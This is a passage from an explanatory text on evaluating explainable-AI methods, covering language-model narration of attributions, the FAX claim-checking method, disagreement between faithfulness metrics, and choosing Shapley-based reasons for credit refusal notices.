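Language models can also put the results of other explanation methods into words. EvalxNLP sends SHAP's scores to a version of Llama, which describes them in sentences for people who find lists of numbers hard to read. Dhaini and colleagues instruct Llama to describe the scores and not to add its own explanation of the prediction. This lowers the risk of invented reasons, but if the scores are unfaithful to the model being explained, the description will be too.

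A language model can also turn a correct attribution into a false sentence. For example, it might describe the Shapley values of the earlier patient's two drugs as "stopping either drug would lower her risk by 0.25", which is only half the true effect. A reader who sees only that sentence can't check it against the Shapley values.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, propose a check for systems in which a language model chooses explanation tools, runs them and writes up the results. Their method, FAX, works as follows:

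1. The language model drafts an explanation using tools such as SHAP.
2. It splits the draft into separate claims, such as "the program made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron".
3. It tests doubtful claims by editing the input and running the explained model again, up to three times per claim. If removing the iron doesn't change the action, the claim fails.
4. It rewrites the explanation, dropping or correcting failed claims and leaving out or qualifying those it couldn't settle.

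To test FAX, Kim and colleagues trained three programs to play Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. One sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. The programs are neural networks but not language models. The benchmark has 41 questions about them, such as why a program collects wood or when it will sleep.

The scoring resembles counterfactual simulation, with a language model in place of a person. This evaluator reads the explanation and writes five predictions, each with a change to the game and the action that the explanation implies the program would then take. The program then runs on each changed game, and the faithfulness score is the share of correct predictions.

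| What produced the explanation | Faithfulness | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation tools, with no language model | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| FAX without the checking step | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| FAX, with reflection instead of checking | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

A language model with access to SHAP and the other tools did barely better than one that had never examined the program. Asking the model to reflect on its draft didn't help either. When Kim and colleagues scored both versions of the same drafts, the versions whose claims had been checked scored 0.22 higher than the versions revised by reflection (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28).

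FAX has an advantage here because it checks claims by editing the game, which is also how the benchmark scores them. When an explanation reports the result of such an edit, the evaluator has an easy prediction to make. The evaluator also writes different tests for each explanation, so an explanation that claims less may get easier tests. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they did not give any rival system the same number of extra runs without the focus on claims. With a smaller evaluator, FAX's score fell to 0.28, still ahead of the next best at 0.17. The study had no human participants, and even with checking, more than half of the predictions were wrong. Checking also raised the number of tokens processed per question from about 15,000 to 39,000.

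A language model can easily appear to understand a classifier when the data are familiar. On the diabetes, COMPAS and German credit data, where guessing scores about 0.5, the language model without tools scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70. A language model's training text already links high glucose to diabetes, so the model can predict what a reasonable classifier will do without learning anything about the particular classifier.

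Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each dataset, such as glucose, and retrained the classifiers. FAX scored 0.71. The score of the model without tools fell, to 0.68 in one place in the paper and 0.60 in another. Most of the fall came from COMPAS, and its score on the diabetes data rose. The experiment gives only mixed evidence of how much prior knowledge inflates the scores, but a score of 0.74 without any access to the classifier is reason enough to include such a comparison in every simulation test.

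Other tools translate a language model's internal activity into text instead of scoring its input. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a list of its internal numbers in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. The reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variation, but the descriptions can contain false details, such as a king the text never mentions. In one test, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and fed the resulting difference back into the model. About half the time, this changed the rhyme the model was planning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that monitoring a model's internal activity directly is becoming more urgent because newer models do more of their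 thinking without writing it down.

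## Do the metrics agree, and what should decide between them?

The evaluation library Quantus offers more than 30 metrics for scoring explanations, and several are supposed to measure faithfulness. A hospital that tries them all on its network will probably find that different metrics favour different explanation methods. This disagreement could be noise, which more data would reduce. It could also mean that the metrics measure different things, in which case the hospital needs a reason to prefer one.

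### Consistency from image to image

Psychologists call a questionnaire *valid* if it measures what it is meant to measure and *reliable* if it gives consistent results. We can't check whether a faithfulness metric is valid without knowing the correct explanations, but we can check whether it is reliable, and an unreliable metric can't be valid. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) adapted psychologists' reliability tests for this purpose in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*.

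They trained one network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and explained its predictions for 10,000 test images using gradients, Gradient × Input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the score back through the network layer by layer. For comparison, they added an edge detector, which ignores the network. Two of their metrics were removal tests, one replacing the most important pixels first and the other the least important. The third changed one pixel at a time and correlated the pixels' attributions with the resulting drops in score.

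For each image, a metric ranks the explanation methods. Krippendorff's α measures how well these rankings agree:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

α is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than random ones would. The table shows α without the edge detector. The figures for the two removal tests are with 100 of the 1,024 pixels replaced.

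| Metric | Replaced with the average colour | Replaced with random colours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most important pixels first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least important pixels first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest value to 0.48. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable.

Low agreement doesn't always mean the metric is flawed, since one method may really explain frogs better and another ships. But it limits what a user can learn from a leaderboard. Suppose one method beats another on 5,500 of 10,000 images. That lead is very unlikely to be chance, so the first method is clearly better on average. Yet someone who relies on it for a single image, such as a clinician explaining one patient's scan, has a 45% chance of getting the worse explanation.

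The two removal tests also gave nearly opposite overall rankings. When the most important pixels were removed first, Gradient × Input or SHAP did best, depending on the replacement colour. When the least important were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and Gradient × Input came last. Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons. An edge detector gives low importance to large areas of plain colour, where replacing pixels removes little information. SHAP and Gradient × Input also give negative scores to pixels that count against the prediction, so those pixels are removed first, which should raise the network's confidence. But the network was already more than 99% confident about 59% of the images, which left almost no room for a rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, both methods did better than a random pixel order.

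Different metrics also often disagreed when scoring the same method's maps. For SHAP, the correlation between the one-pixel metric and the test that removes the most important pixels first was 0.00. The correlation between the two removal tests ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. Even the 0.77 may reflect disagreement, because a high score is better on one test and a low score is better on the other. If these are raw scores, the images that SHAP explains best by one test tend to be those it explains worst by the other. A possible reason is that some predictions are fragile, so removing any pixels lowers the score.

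All of this comes from one network and one dataset. Tomsett and colleagues present it as evidence that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are, and advise users to repeat the checks on their own data. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adopted two of the checks.

### Seventeen methods and 20 metrics

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents a much larger comparison, the LATEC benchmark. It applies 17 explanation methods to images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three networks for each type of data. It scores the results on 11 metrics of faithfulness, six of stability and three of complexity, which makes 7,560 combinations.

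The table gives some of the faithfulness ranks for images, from 1 (best) to 17. Expected Gradients is another name for GradientShap. LRP attention combines a transformer's attention weights with relevance scores passed back through its layers.

| Method | Pixel flipping | Region perturbation | Insertion | ROAD | Infidelity | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP attention | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 17 |
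| Expected Gradients | 4 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 6 | 5 | 12 | 8 | 13 |
| Occlusion | 16 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| KernelSHAP | 15 | 17 | 16 | 11 | 17 | 8 |

LRP attention came first on three of these metrics and last on another. "Sufficiency" here measures whether images with similar heat maps get the same predicted label. A removal test has the same name, so a user who compares "sufficiency" scores from two papers may be comparing unrelated quantities. Occlusion, which finds importance by covering squares, ranked 16th on pixel flipping and third on region perturbation, although the two tests sound alike. Both start with the most important parts of the image, but pixel flipping blacks out pixels, while region perturbation replaces square patches with random values.

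Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics for each property agreed about a method's rank more than random ranks would. For KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, they did in a large majority of cases. For occlusion, Gradient × Input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM), they did in only about 27%. Some of the other 73% are likely cases of moderate agreement, which a test on three, six or 11 ranks can easily miss. But at the study's threshold, about 10% of cases would pass the test by chance.

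Metrics can also agree because a method was run with inadequate settings. They agree about KernelSHAP on images mainly because it did badly on nearly all of them, but its poor ranks may reflect the settings more than the method. According to the paper's list of settings, KernelSHAP drew only ten samples per image to score a grid of roughly 200 patches, which is too few to determine that many scores. LIME also had ten samples and did badly.

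The three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues still distrust them. All three treat each pixel separately, so they rate a map with one compact highlighted region as more complex than a map with scattered, isolated pixels, even though the compact map looks simpler to a person.

For leaderboards, Klein and colleagues recommend ranking the methods separately on each metric, then reporting each method's average rank and how widely its ranks vary. On this basis they suggest Expected Gradients as a first choice, but note that no method did well on every property and type of data. Rankings were fairly similar across datasets of the same type but changed greatly between images, scans and point clouds.

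Reporting the spread is clearly better than publishing only an average. But an average rank depends on how many similar metrics it includes. On the three-dimensional scans, three of the 11 faithfulness metrics ranked all 17 methods in the same order, and much of that order matches the order in which the paper lists the methods. This looks more like tied scores than agreement, yet these metrics supply three of the 11 ranks being averaged. Ranks also show only how the methods compare with each other, so the top-ranked method could still be unfaithful.

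### The same problem in tables

Pereira and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 32 tabular datasets. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model on each, explained a few predictions per class with Captum and scored the explanations with Quantus. They grouped the results by model accuracy. The table shows the range of the groups' average scores.

| Metric | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation |
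| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness estimate (1 is best) | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.79 to 0.99 |
| Selectivity (0 is best) | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Max-sensitivity (0 is best) | 0.13 to 0.63 | 1.21 to 3.14 | 0.52 to 12.80 |

Feature ablation is occlusion with each feature's average as the baseline. The faithfulness estimate correlates attributions with changes of the same kind, and Pereira and colleagues point out that this can raise ablation's score. A leaderboard using this metric could have the same winner every time. Selectivity removes features in order of importance, and the three methods' scores on it never differed by more than 0.041 within a group, so a leaderboard using it could have no meaningful winner.

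LIME had the lowest max-sensitivity in every group, despite being the least faithful by the first metric. The settings may explain both results. Pereira and colleagues gave LIME 200 altered rows and a very narrow kernel, and the datasets had 93 features on average. Few rows would then be close enough to the original to influence the fit, and the ridge penalty would pull most coefficients towards zero, where they can't change much from one input to the next.

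The stability results are also odd, because in some groups LIME's average sensitivity was higher than its maximum, which is impossible if both came from the same altered inputs.

### Testing a metric by its reactions

If nobody can check a metric against correct explanations, one can still check whether it behaves sensibly. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, built a tool called MetaQuantus to do this. It changes things whose effects a tester can observe, namely the input and the model's weights, and looks for two kinds of failure:

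- **Too little resilience to noise.** A minor change, one that leaves the model's prediction about the same, should barely affect the metric's results.
- **Too little reaction to disruption.** A change that wrecks the explanation process, such as randomising the weights, should affect the results clearly.

The second check matters because a metric that always returned 0.5 would pass the first. In the paper's opening example, a network recognises handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, and the gradient method ranks first or last of three methods depending on the faithfulness metric.

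A metric can pass both checks without measuring faithfulness. Suppose a metric measures how much of a heat map falls on the animal in a photograph. Slight noise would hardly change the score, and randomising the network's weights would probably scatter the map and lower the score. But this metric measures plausibility, as the husky example showed. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that their checks test reliability, not validity. Failing them is still a good reason to drop a metric.

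### What a metric consists of

Shanklin and colleagues explain why reliable metrics can still conflict. They describe a faithfulness metric as three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rebuild eight metrics this way and prove that each rebuilt version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The table paraphrases five of the eight.

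| Metric | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combined by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The score changes as the attributions predict | Average |
| Comprehensiveness | Top features removed | The score falls a lot | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top feature removed, then top two, and so on | The score falls a lot | Average |
| Sufficiency | Everything except the top features removed | The score stays high | One comparison |
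| PGU | Noise added to all but the top features | The score hardly moves | Average |

Infidelity depends on which altered inputs are used. For the earlier patient who smokes and takes two drugs, the Shapley values have an average error of about 0.04 if the altered inputs remove one feature at a time, but no error if the only altered input removes all three features.

The other two choices also change the result, even though every calculation is correct. If the tester removes one feature at a time but reports the worst error instead of the average, the result rises to 0.0625. If the test only requires the score to move in the predicted direction, the same Shapley values get a perfect result, because every removal lowers the score as predicted.

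Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three reasons why measurements of one thing can conflict. People may have rival ideas of what the thing is. They may share an idea that is too general to measure until someone fills in the details. Or they may agree on exactly what to measure but use imperfect instruments. If two thermometers read 19 and 21 degrees, the instruments are imperfect, and it makes sense to calibrate them or average their readings. A day's highest temperature and its average temperature also differ, but calibration won't remove that difference, and a user has to know which one she needs.

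They argue that faithfulness metrics conflict mostly because the way to read an explanation is left unspecified. All eight metrics judge an explanation by the model's outputs, but people can read the same attributions as a prediction, a ranking or a shortlist, and requiring accuracy doesn't determine which of these to check. If this is right, an average rank over 11 faithfulness metrics combines measurements of different things, and adding more metrics won't bring it closer to a true ranking.

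The argument is convincing for these eight metrics, but their common standard comes partly from how Shanklin and colleagues selected them. Their framework only admits metrics that compare the model's outputs on different inputs. This excludes ROAR, which retrains the model, and any test of whether an explanation matches the computation inside the network. Someone who thinks faithfulness is about that internal computation has a rival concept of faithfulness, not another version of the one these metrics share. Imperfect measurement also contributes to the disagreement between metrics. Two versions of Tomsett and colleagues' test that differ only in the replacement colour have correlations of 0.57 to 0.77, and some of the difference is presumably noise from the random colours.

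Shanklin and colleagues quote two harsher conclusions. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Azzolin and colleagues, who study neural networks for graphs, doubted whether faithfulness is always "a sensible design goal". The first criticism applies whatever the purpose, because a metric whose results depend on chance is useless. The second is a persuasive argument against raising a faithfulness score for its own sake, but it would be a poor reason to give up on accuracy where someone has a right to accurate reasons. Azzolin and colleagues recommend choosing a metric's settings according to the task, which is close to Shanklin and colleagues' view.

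### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on such a case. In the United States, a lender who refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", a duty that Congress introduced in 1976 and Regulation B implements. The official interpretation requires the reasons to be accurate and forbids leaving out a factor that was a principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or use a particular method to choose the reasons.

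The consumer finance regulator said in 2022 that the duty applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the law and official interpretation it was based on haven't changed. A 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B but kept the notice requirement.

Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. It works as follows:

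1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's among the factors, using Shapley values. The score is the log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

The bank's procedure implies a metric because it ranks some notices above others, though the bank didn't present it as one. Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct that metric. It replaces the applicant's values with the reference's for randomly chosen groups of factors, drawn with the same relative weights as in KernelSHAP. A notice does well if the score tends to fall further when the group contains more of the factors the notice names. The metric combines the results as a correlation. Shanklin and colleagues prove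 that, among notices of the same length, the one the bank's procedure would choose always ranks highest on this metric. One can then ask whether the law supports each choice in the metric's design.

The main reason given for a credit decision can depend on the reference profile. Suppose each year of credit history lowers the log-odds by 0.1, and each percentage point of the credit limit in use raises them by 0.03. An applicant has two years of history and uses 60% of her limit. Compared with an excellent profile, with 15 years of history and 20% of the limit in use, her history accounts for 1.3 and her credit use for 1.2, so a notice with one reason would list her history. Compared with someone who only just qualified, with four years of history and 35% in use, her history accounts for 0.2 and her credit use for 0.75, so the notice would list her credit use.

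Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant when it could have approved her, and the law is partly meant to show people where they fell short. An example in the official interpretation also compares applicants with those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

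The purpose of the notice supports this conclusion better than the text of the rules does. The official interpretation's second example compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, so a lender who used that average would also be following an official example.

**Interactions.** Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high use of credit raise her log-odds by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

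| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor matched the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. If the credit bureau had misreported her use of credit, the notice would give her no reason to check it, even though correcting that entry would help more than correcting either listed factor.

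Ranking factors by the last column, the effect of correcting each one alone, has the same weakness as occlusion. If either of two bad factors were enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one wouldn't remove it, so neither would appear in the notice. Even in the example, this ranking doesn't give the best advice. Its top two factors are credit history and use of credit, and correcting both lowers the log-odds by only 4. Correcting the bank's two reasons lowers them by 5.5, and correcting late payments and use of credit lowers them by 7. If the applicant needed a fall of 6 to qualify, correcting the pair chosen by either rule wouldn't be enough.

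Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't settle how to treat interactions. Dividing a joint effect makes sense if "principal reasons" means the largest shares of responsibility, and less sense if the notice should direct people to the changes or errors that matter most. A bank that uses Shapley values therefore has to defend the first reading. Shanklin and colleagues leave the metric's other two choices, the favourable response and the use of a correlation, for later work.

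Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn that this freedom lets people adjust a metric's settings until a preferred method wins. They call for standard metrics that resist manipulation, partly because Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent and companies will need a way to show that theirs are. One standard for every use would stop people from adjusting settings to suit a method, but it would also favour whichever methods resemble it, as the faithfulness estimate favours ablation. It seems better to fix a metric for each use, such as credit notices, before anyone sees the results. Seth and Sankarapu likewise want benchmarks for particular sectors, such as healthcare and finance.

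### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, but they don't present it as an agreed standard. The table condenses the checklist and includes the answers for their example, a model that predicts loan defaults.

| What to state | Answers in the illustration |
| --- | --- |
| The model and the output explained | A tree ensemble; one applicant's probability of default |
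| What counts as a feature | 14 columns |
| The baseline or background data | 1,000 training records |
| What "absent" means | Filled in from the background data |
| How the method samples or combines features | Exact TreeSHAP |
| Which mathematical properties hold | The standard Shapley properties |
| Approximation error and random seeds | None, since the calculation is exact |
| Whether scrambling the model changes the result | It does |
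| A faithfulness score and a stability score | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| Known weaknesses in this setting | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The first seven answers would clear up many of the disagreements between SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, because they state what each number means. The ninth is weaker because it gives no stability score, although the checklist includes one, and because a reader can't tell whether an infidelity of 0.012 is good.

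The earlier model 2x₁ + x₂ shows why. At the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, the exact Shapley values are (2, 3). If the random changes are noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the illustration, these values have an infidelity of 0.04. The gradient, (2, 1), scores 0, which is the best possible, and an explanation that gives both features zero scores 0.05. The correct Shapley values score only slightly better than the all-zero explanation because infidelity with small noise measures how well an explanation matches the model's slopes, which Shapley values don't measure.

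A useful report would therefore add the score of a trivial or random explanation on the same test. It would also show how much the scores vary from case to case, since Tomsett and colleagues found that averages hide this variation. It would include results from metrics that gave a different ranking. Shanklin and colleagues also ask that a report state exactly what claim the metric checks and why that claim suits the use.

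For the credit notice, the claim might be that "these two factors account for the largest shares of the gap between your application and one that just qualified." An auditor can recompute those shares. The wording also doesn't promise the applicant that fixing the two factors would get her the loan, which the Shapley values don't show.
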